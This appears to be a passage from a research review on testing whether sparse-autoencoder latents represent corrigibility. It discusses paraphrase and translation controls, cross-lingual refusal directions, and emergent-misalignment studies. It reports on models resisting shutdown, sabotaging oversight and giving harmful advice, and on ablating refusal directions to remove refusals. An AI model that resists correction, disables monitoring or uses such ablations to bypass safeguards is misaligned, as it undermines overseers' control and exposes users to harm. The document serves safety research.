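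Huang and colleagues tried a different remedy that keeps the latents at the token level for most of training. They added a penalty to the training loss when a latent that was active on a text ranked too low on a paraphrase of that text. With the penalty, rare GPT-2 latents still fired on 56% of paraphrases of new texts, up from 47%. The penalty helped by less than two percentage points in Qwen and not at all in Gemma.

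### A two-by-two test for oversight

*Beyond Token Scale* uses rewritten passages to vary the words and the reasoning separately. A test of a corrigibility latent can vary oversight words and real demands on the model separately too.

| | Real demand on the model | No demand on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight words present | "Shut down now and end your session." | "Shut down the server in the basement." |
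| Oversight words absent | "That's enough for tonight. Leave the rest to me." | "Put this soup recipe into metric units." |

The request about the server is useful because the model still has to obey an instruction, but nobody is overseeing the model itself. Some of the prompts with no demand should also discuss oversight. A news report about a law requiring off switches would use oversight words, while an essay on whether people should have the final say over machines could avoid them. The five explanations for a broadly firing latent then predict different results.

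| Explanation | Words and demand | Words only | Demand only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tendency | Fires | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Topic | Fires | Fires on the news report but not the server request | Fires | Fires only on the essay |
| Surface cue | Fires | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Broader trait, such as agreeableness | Fires | Fires if the model agrees to a request | Fires | Fires if the model agrees to a request |
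| Shared detector | Fires | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |

All five explanations predict that the feature fires when a prompt contains both oversight wording and a real demand, so counting how often it fires on ordinary oversight prompts cannot distinguish them. Rewording the prompts cannot distinguish one tendency from a shared detector, because both respond to real demands and predict the same firing in every case. Telling those two apart requires interventions.

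The results can be summarized as two effects. The effect of demand is the average rise in the firing rate when a real demand is added, with and without oversight words. The effect of words is the average rise when the words are added, with and without a demand. Here are three invented latents:

| Latent | Words and demand | Words only | Demand only | Neither | Effect of demand | Effect of words |
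|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 20% | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 15 points |
| D | 95% | 85% | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 80 points |
| E | 95% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 45 points | 45 points |

Latent C mostly tracks demands, and latent D mostly tracks words. Latent E fires almost only when both are present, as we might expect from a context-specific patch tied to the wording of the training examples. This pattern isn't visible in the averages, so the researcher should also report the effect of demand separately for prompts with and without the words. For E, that effect is 85 points with the words and 5 points without them. With 100 independent prompts of each kind, the margin of error on either average effect is at most about 10 points.

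Researchers need to run this test in every scenario family, though some are harder to reword than others. A monitoring notice could become "From today, Priya will see everything you type", and a limit on access could become "Look at the live database all you like, but leave it as it is". The list of words to remove should include the latent's own top tokens, because researchers may not guess the cue. If they are comparing several latents, they should remove the top tokens of all of them, to avoid the imbalance in *Beyond Token Scale*.

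Grammar can also be a cue, as the latent for "First, I need to" shows. If every real demand is a command and every other prompt is a description, a latent for commands will look like a latent for oversight. Both groups should therefore contain commands, questions and plain statements.

A latent's failure to fire on a reworded demand means little if the model did not recognize the demand. "Leave the rest to me" is vague, and a model that carries on working may have misunderstood it. The researcher should therefore record whether the model stops work as well as whether the latent fires. If the model stops and the latent doesn't fire, the model can evidently defer in that situation without the latent.

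*The Secret Agenda* reports a similar result for deception. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, did not fire in most examples of models lying during a game. Of the latents expected to respond, only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. A latent whose label comes from text about deception may not respond when a model deceives someone without using words about deception.

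Even if a prompt avoids the word "stop", the model may use it in its reply, for example by answering "Leave the rest to me" with "I'll stop now". Measuring the feature at the last token before the reply avoids this problem. To study the reply as well, the researcher can exclude the listed words and the tokens just after them, since a word can affect the activations that follow it.

Rewording in English leaves some words and sentence patterns in common. Translation would change them much more thoroughly. Researchers can also control the wording earlier, by removing shutdown vocabulary from the training data.

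## Changing the language: what multilingual features show

Translation changes a sentence more than rewording can. A Chinese version of "Shut down now and end your session" expresses the same demand in different words, script and grammar, so a latent that fires on both versions is not responding to the English phrase. But a latent for the topic of oversight should also fire on both, because translation preserves the topic as well as the demand.

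### One concept in several languages

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language they show, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the SAE. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

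A latent for errors in code passed a stricter test. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions. It also fired on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. So it responded to errors in code across programming languages, rather than to misspellings. A corrigibility latent should likewise fire on a Chinese order to stop work but not on a Chinese notice about a steelworks.

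Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into latents for safety-related concepts, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which measured how much of the model's activity different languages share. The researchers translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and recorded every latent that fired anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

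overlap = latents active in both versions / latents active in either version

Suppose 400 latents fire on an English paragraph, 350 on its French translation and 250 on both. Then 500 fire on at least one version, and the overlap is 250/500, or 0.5. Some latents fire on almost any text, so the researchers also compared unrelated paragraphs. If 350 latents fired on an unrelated French paragraph and 100 of them also fired on the English one, the overlap would be about 0.15, and only the overlap above that level would reflect shared meaning.

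The overlap in latents between languages was high in the middle layers and low near the beginning and end of the model. The proportion of latents shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for languages with different alphabets. Latents that fire in several languages are therefore common in a large model, so firing in several languages does little to distinguish a latent for deference from other latents.

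Some latents also fired in every language without strongly influencing the answer in every language. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 latents in the shared part of the computation fired on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced all three answers enough to remain in the researchers' simplified diagrams.

### Scoring a single latent

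An overlap of 0.5 leaves open whether a particular latent is among the shared ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, score latents individually. They count the short passages on which a latent fires in each of five languages, convert the counts to shares *p*, and calculate

score = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 5

The score uses the same entropy measure as the effective number of families, rescaled so that a latent that fires in only one language scores 0 and one that fires equally often in all five scores 1. A latent can score high even if it fires much more often in one language than in the others. For example, one that fires on 100 English passages and 20 in each of the other four languages scores 0.81, so researchers should report the firing rate in each language beside the score.

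Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In the 12-layer models, scores were lowest in the early and late layers and highest in the middle, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, so the shared latents do not require a model to translate everything into English internally.

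Some latents are specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them by subtracting a latent's average activation in nine languages from its average in a tenth. Ablating the top two latents for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected its predictions in other languages far less. These latents also respond to context. A latent for Spanish became more active on a French or Korean noun when the noun ended a Spanish sentence.

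The depth of such latents is less clear. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many of them in the middle to late layers, which overlap with the layers where Harrasse and colleagues found the most sharing. Both findings can be true, because a layer can hold some latents for one language and many that all languages share. The choice of languages also matters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script influences how models represent languages more than linguistic structure does. Spanish and French translations alone would therefore be a weak test of an English latent, and Chinese or Arabic would be better.

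### Shared grammar

The most thorough evidence that shared latents have an effect concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, which learned mostly from English, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. For each language and each concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from a model's activations. They then listed the 32 latents that most influenced each classifier.

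These lists overlapped by up to 50% for the same concept in different languages. At 50%, two lists share about 21 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Lists for different concepts overlapped by 14% on average, so most of the sharing was specific to the concept.

Ablating every latent shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' performance in Llama to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so a few very general latents accounted for most of the drop. Steering with a single latent also often changed the tense, number or gender in the model's translations, usually without altering the other two.

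But Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on what the model wrote. They call this the difference between "knowing" and "saying".

### Refusal in 14 languages

Refusing a harmful request is a behavior, so it resembles deference more closely than grammar does. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). In each language they computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request. The directions were roughly parallel across languages.

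Directions taken from different languages also had similar effects. Suppressing a direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai removed most refusals in the other languages too. Strengthening one taken from English, German or Thai brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most of the other languages. This is stronger evidence of generality than shared firing, because the same direction changed the model's behavior in languages that were not used to compute it.

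Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models in the main comparison complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages. A direction can therefore work across languages even when the model's behavior differs greatly between them.

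Wang and colleagues attribute the unequal behaviour to how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. But separation measured this way cannot be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

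### Correcting for the ceiling

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, notes that only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource (having little text and few tools for building language models). She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

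These starting rates make raw changes misleading. Suppressing refusal can raise compliance by up to 95 points in English but only 8 in Tajik. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room available:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is only 7.1 points, but it is 89% of the possible increase, so Δ is 0.89. Her compliance rates give the following values for all 16 combinations:

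| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The directions transfer across languages to different degrees. The English direction works in every language tested and the Belarusian one in nearly all of them, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions have little or none of the expected effect in either Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably influence refusal in any language. That is too strong for the Tajik direction, which closed 63% of the gap in Belarusian and 30% in English.

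The correction also magnifies noise when compliance is already high. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in English and 0.125 in Tajik. Ivanova's 95% interval for the Tajik direction's effect on Tajik runs from 89.9% to 94.1% compliance, so Δ could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26 even if the starting rate is exact. The −1.30 for Bashkir is too large for this kind of noise to explain. Suppressing the supposed refusal direction reduced compliance by about 16 points, so the direction probably represents something other than a tendency to refuse.

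The choice of layer could explain part of the failure. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembles the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction does so around layers 20 to 25. An SAE trained on layer 30 could miss a deference latent in Bashkir for the same reason. The study also covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which helps least with Bashkir.

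### Why behaviour differs between languages

If a model defers in English but not in Amharic, it may fail to recognise the demand in Amharic, or it may recognise the demand and not act on it. Research on refusal has found evidence of both.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a harmfulness direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher on this direction than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall and often did not reach the range in which the model refuses.

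A threshold set on English text could make a corrigibility latent appear not to fire in Swahili when it only fires more weakly there. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved their threshold. A researcher studying corrigibility could set the threshold for each language using ordinary chat prompts in that language.

Balani and Panda (2026) object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the harmless requests in that study were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first with harmless requests from an unrelated source and then with prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above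 a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Language, in Qwen2.5 7B | Unrelated harmless requests | Similarly worded requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The classifier seemed to detect harm in Amharic almost as well as in English on the easy comparison, but it was barely better than chance on the hard one. Balani and Panda contradict themselves about which half of XSTest they labelled harmful, but either way the classifier had to separate prompts that look alike.

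Poor translation could also explain the loss in AUROC. To test this, the prompts were translated back into English and compared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same match scores, but Telugu lost 0.208 of AUROC, Arabic 0.039 and Vietnamese 0.019. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss. It could still matter for individual prompts, because the score counts shared runs of characters, and changing one word can make a safe prompt unsafe while barely affecting the score.

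Models retain some information about harm in low-resource languages, as Aziz and colleagues found, but less than easy comparisons suggest. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests reappears along the same direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was under 10% for nearly every combination of language and model.

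A small difference can still separate the two groups. Suppose harmful and harmless requests average 30 and 10 along the direction in English, but 12 and 10.5 in Hausa. Hausa retains only 7.5% of the difference, but a classifier could still tell the groups apart if scores within each varied by only a few tenths. This cannot explain why some of the values were negative, as in Llama, where harmful Amharic requests scored lower than harmless ones. Depth may also matter, since Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements from layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues read Llama at layer 10.

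### Translating the oversight tests

Given these results, translation is most useful for ruling out the surface-cue explanation and much less useful for ruling out the topic explanation, because a topic latent would also fire on the translated text.

Researchers therefore need to translate the controls along with the demands. They should run the two-by-two test in every language, because comparing shutdown notices with soup recipes would be as easy a test as the one that made the Amharic classifier look better than it was. Some cues, including chat markers, file names, code and English technical terms, also survive translation unless researchers remove them.

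The model's behaviour needs measuring in each language too. Here are three possible results for a latent that fires on most English demands and accompanies deference there:

| Result in Tajik | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The latent fires and the model defers | Something shared between the languages recognises the demand, and may produce the deference |
| The latent fires and the model carries on working | The latent recognises the demand or its topic, but is not enough to produce deference |
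| The latent does not fire and the model defers | The model can defer in Tajik without this latent |

Based on the refusal studies, we would expect the second result in low-resource languages. It would be evidence against the latent being the whole disposition, though the disposition could still exist and be too weak in Tajik to change the outcome. If the latent does not fire and the model keeps working, the researcher should check that the model can follow ordinary Tajik instructions.

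Doing the corrigibility training in English alone would help, because the researcher could then check whether the latent strengthened as much in Chinese as in English, again compared with the politeness control. An equal rise would show that training changed something the two languages share. But the change could still be in how strongly the model represents the topic, since the languages share middle-layer latents for many topics anyway.

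Ten translations of one prompt are no more independent than ten prompts from one template, because they all describe the same situation. A literal translation of "A newer model takes over your job tonight" keeps the same speaker, warning and order of events. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite translated prompts in locally natural ways. Within a language, the directions computed from the literal and rewritten versions were nearly identical, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Testing whether a latent depends on the structure of the scenario requires changing what the model is doing when it receives the demand.

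## Changing the task: latents shared by different tasks and training sets

A latent that keeps firing when the wording and language change may still be specific to one kind of task. Researchers can check whether it fires and affects behaviour in several tasks within one model. They can also train copies of a model on different datasets and check whether the same latent grows stronger in each copy. Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which misbehaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects. A developer who trains a model to accept correction hopes that this behaviour will spread in the same way.

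### Bad advice in eight fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. A ninth dataset contained insecure code. They then asked each model 44 other questions and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

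A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked for quick ways to make money. All the bad datasets caused this kind of misalignment, but matching datasets of good advice and secure code did not. Learned responses to questions about brakes and oil would not produce that answer, so training must have changed something broader.

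To find out what had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

1. They measured how much each latent's average activation on the 44 questions rose after training, averaged over nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 latents that rose most and numbered them by rank.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
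3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

Adding these latents' directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In web text it fires most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the "toxic persona" latent. In their main comparison, the rise in its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whichever field the training data came from.

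They suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, and that playing a bad one makes bad advice more likely. Strengthening that character therefore helps the model fit bad-advice training data, but also brings in the rest of the character's behaviour. Steering the original model with latent #10 made it better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every good-advice dataset. Strengthening this one existing latent was thus an easy way to fit many different datasets. If GPT-4o had a similar latent for deferring to overseers, training on any kind of correction might strengthen it.

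### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Even here, one latent did not account for the whole trait. Wang and colleagues profiled each model on a wider range of misbehaviour, then profiled the original model while steering it with each latent. Steering with latent #10 produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with #31, a latent for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's profile matched that of any one latent. If all the datasets had strengthened a single trait, the models would have misbehaved in the same ways, though to different degrees.

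Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found the same thing by measuring only behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out questions from the training domain. Each score was the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise. They also measured each model's overall misalignment on a standard set of eight questions.

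Among pairs with identical overall rates, the median largest gap on any one behaviour was 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the original models, since the two models in a pair could come from different ones. The overall rate still explained about 60% of the variation in the profiles. Both studies therefore suggest a large common component and others that depend on the model and the data.

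The format of the training data also affects the misalignment direction a model learns. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that different bad datasets produce nearly the same direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code the similarity was −0.04. Rewriting the medical advice as code, without changing its content, reduced the similarity to 0.46 in a Qwen model.

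Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised its misalignment to 15.28%. Two training sets can therefore produce similar behaviour through changes that are not interchangeable.

This need not conflict with the shared latent in GPT-4o, because two directions can share a latent and still be nearly at right angles. If two directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the shared latent, and their remaining components are at right angles, their cosine is only 0.09. The models also differ, and Li and colleagues computed whole directions rather than SAE latents.

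For each of 822 questions, they also measured how far the original model's activations lay from the centre of its activations on the training prompts. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were prompted to act evil, rather than fine-tuned, showed no consistent pattern like this.

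*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts activations in fairly similar ways on training prompts and evaluation questions. So a shared change can affect many subjects but weaken as they become less familiar. A model trained to accept shutdown might defer reliably about being replaced, less often about being monitored, and hardly at all about a court order.

A broad effect can also depend on a narrow condition. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The models also misbehaved on other subjects, but only with the trigger. Corrigibility training could similarly instil broad deference that appears only when the prompt resembles the training conversations.

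### Estimating what contributed to an answer

A latent's activation can rise sharply without the latent causing the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular completion.

Let *L* be the loss on the completion, which is higher when the model considers the completion less likely. At token *t* of the prompt, *a*ₜ is the activation list and *g*ₜ is the gradient, which gives the change in *L* for a small increase in each activation. If *ā* is the average activation list over many prompts and *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction, the attribution is

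δᵢ,ₜ = −(*g*ₜ · *d*ᵢ) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

The first bracket measures how quickly the loss changes along the latent's direction, and the second measures how far the activations exceed their average in that direction. If they equal −0.2 and 3, the attribution is 0.6, which means that resetting the activations to their average in that direction would raise the loss by about 0.6. If *L* is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, the probability would fall to about 55% of its former value.

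The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two values, so it can be badly wrong where the gradient changes quickly. But it is faster than testing each latent exactly. A single gradient gives estimates for all two million latents, while exact tests would take a separate run of the model for each one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the same average for another completion of the prompt that lacked the behaviour. This comparison would suit corrigibility well. If a model sometimes accepts a shutdown notice and sometimes argues with it, the prompt's words, topic and activations are the same in both cases. A latent for the topic would score highly only if it also made one response more likely than the other.

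They applied the method to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. For both models, the 100 latents with the highest attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than did the 100 whose activation had changed most.

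The same latent came first in both lists. It also steered a separate, well-behaved model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other latent tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. But the words its direction most promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it fires most on emotionally charged political writing. GPT-5 described the steered text as provocative and incendiary, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this the "provocative" latent.

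The latent may represent an over-the-top style, which makes a model more likely both to recommend something violent and to tell an angry user that everyone else is wrong. This explanation is simpler than a disposition to harm users, which the two steering results might suggest on their own. Of the examples here, this is the clearest case in which one latent affects two behaviours without obviously representing one disposition.

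A corrigibility latent could do the same through the opposite style. Resistance to shutdown often involves argument or indignation, so steering a model towards a calm, businesslike tone could make it accept shutdown, correction and retraining more often. The latent would then change behaviour in several scenario families but might not stop a model from calmly disabling its monitoring. Researchers should therefore score tone separately from deference and include scenarios in which the model resists quietly.

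### Latents that protect good behaviour

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after bad-advice training. Many of those with the strongest steering effects relate to giving advice or answering questions. The latent that fell most, #−1, fires on explanatory writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Adding its direction brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

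But subtracting many of the best of these latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. The persona latents could both make the original model misaligned and realign a misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment, while the helpful-assistant latents protect against it.

Corrigibility training might well strengthen a latent of this protective kind, since a helpful assistant already accepts correction. Such a latent could restore deference in a model that had started to resist, even if removing it from a cooperative model changed nothing. Its firing across many oversight situations would also be uninformative, because latent #−1 fires most on the chat marker that opens the assistant's turn. Many of the chat-only latents in crosscoders also fire most on chat markers.

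### Replication in four open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a control trained on good advice in the same field.

Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many represented the structure of a conversation or particular tokens. Using the latents' labels, the researchers picked about 30 per model that looked relevant, but only 20% of those caused misalignment under steering. Almost none did among 50 random latents from the same lists in each of three models, so the labels did help to find latents that cause misalignment.

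The size of the rise was no guide to a latent's effect. Four latents from Gemma 3 illustrate this:

| Latent | Rank of rise, legal | Rank of rise, medical | Rank of rise, security | Misalignment under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 87 | 120 | 92 | 62.08% |
| Sarcastic asides | 30 | 24 | 32 | 11.25% |
| Taboo content | 31 | 6,834 | 56 | 8.75% |
| Lethal force | 200 | 4,063 | Fell | 12.50% |

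In every field, training strengthened the latent for sarcastic asides more than the latent for a harmful jailbreak persona, but the sarcasm latent had less than a fifth as much effect on behaviour. A researcher who ranked corrigibility latents by how consistently training strengthened them could easily miss the one that most affects behaviour.

Even the jailbreak latent's effect varied between models. Subtracting it reduced misalignment from 35.00% to 5.42% in the medical model but only from 25.42% to 16.25% in the legal model. More generally, how strongly a latent could cause misalignment did not predict how strongly it could suppress it. Gemma 2's three strongest latents also produced different kinds of misbehaviour, including fantasies of being worshipped and rigid rules about gender.

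Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of text might have produced these latents. They ran a million web documents through the models and, for each of 23 latents, found the 1,000 documents that activated it most. Some latents responded to stories about villains and domination, and others to a style, such as irony, across many subjects. The models' training data is not public, so these documents show only what kind of writing may have been responsible.

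When the researchers fine-tuned models on these documents, 21 of the 23 latents became more active. But training on human-written documents selected with three of the latents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after another model had cleaned up the text. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did cause misalignment, in up to 10.42% of responses, and few responses were incoherent.

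A latent can therefore become stronger without the behaviour following. Wang and colleagues also saw latent #10 rise substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment in their tests was still zero. They see this as a possible early warning of misalignment. For corrigibility, a stronger latent alone would be disappointing, because the developer needs the model to defer in practice.

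### One model, several tasks

Emergent misalignment compares models trained on different data. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead gave different tasks to one model, Gemma 2 2B. The model had to work out each task from its prompt:

- In copying, it found an earlier occurrence of a string of random words and gave the word that had followed it.
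- In labelling, it learned which words went with which label.
- In rule completion, it applied rules about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- In translation, it followed the pattern of several examples.

For each task, they built 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups, each with its own template or rules. They selected a latent if it fired at the last token before the answer on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the examples in at least 90% of the groups. This left 4 to 78 latents per task in each of three SAE architectures.

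In the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, four of the five latents for the copying task were also among the nine for the labelling task. The overlap was much smaller in the ReLU SAE, whose latents fire whenever their strength is above zero.

Hoang and colleagues then ablated all the selected latents for a task together, on examples the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of latents of the same size, with similar firing rates and strengths. The table gives the remaining accuracy, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

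| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected latents mattered more than the random sets in all 12 combinations, though only slightly for copying in the ReLU SAE. These matched sets are a valuable control because removing any group of very active latents can damage a model. A corrigibility study should use them too, or general damage may look like a loss of deference.

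However, each ablation removed every latent selected for a given task, including any the other tasks did not use, so the results don't show how much the shared latents contributed on their own. To test one corrigibility latent, researchers would have to remove only that latent in every scenario family.

A latent shared across tasks also did not necessarily push the output in one direction. Hoang and colleagues removed each selected latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Of 239 selections, 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for, and 74 of the other 80 had effects scattered across many directions. Only three had a consistent direction. Scattered effects make sense for copying, since the same operation must produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

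Deference also takes different forms across scenarios, such as stopping work, reverting edits or leaving a log running. A latent for a general disposition could therefore promote different words in each scenario, so researchers should judge its effect by whether the model defers. But such varied effects would also be consistent with a shared detector that feeds separate patches. Gemma 2 2B is also a small model, and these tasks are much simpler than deciding whether to accept correction.

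### Applying this to corrigibility

Together, these studies make a shared corrigibility latent quite plausible, because training on different subjects can strengthen the same existing latent, and that latent can influence behaviour far from the training data. They give less reason to expect a single latent that represents only deference, because the strongest shared latents in GPT-4o represented characters and styles, and several of them had separate effects.

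Wang and colleagues' closest test to corrigibility measured oversight sabotage, in which a model could remove safety checks to do better at its task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated on their tests. The fine-tuned model scored zero for broad misalignment but sabotaged oversight more often, and latent #10 became more active. Steering the original model with #10 also increased sabotage, although a latent for descriptions of crimes had a stronger effect. Undermining oversight may therefore share a latent with giving malicious advice. Reducing that latent's activity might prevent some sabotage, but a model that doesn't sabotage its overseers may still ignore their corrections.

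Corrigibility training would be harder to study than bad-advice training. Models may already accept most corrections, as Qwen 3.8 27B did with shutdown requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests, so there may be less change to measure. The training data would also be broader. Wang and colleagues note that narrow data and obvious misbehaviour made their case relatively easy, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect changes in activation to reveal even fewer causal latents after broader training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* cites a warning that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for more general ones.

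Broad training data also makes the results harder to interpret. The model that learned bad car advice had no training examples about making money quickly, so its answer on that topic required generalization. If corrigibility training covers all six scenario families, a model that learned a separate behavior for each could defer as broadly as one that learned a general disposition.

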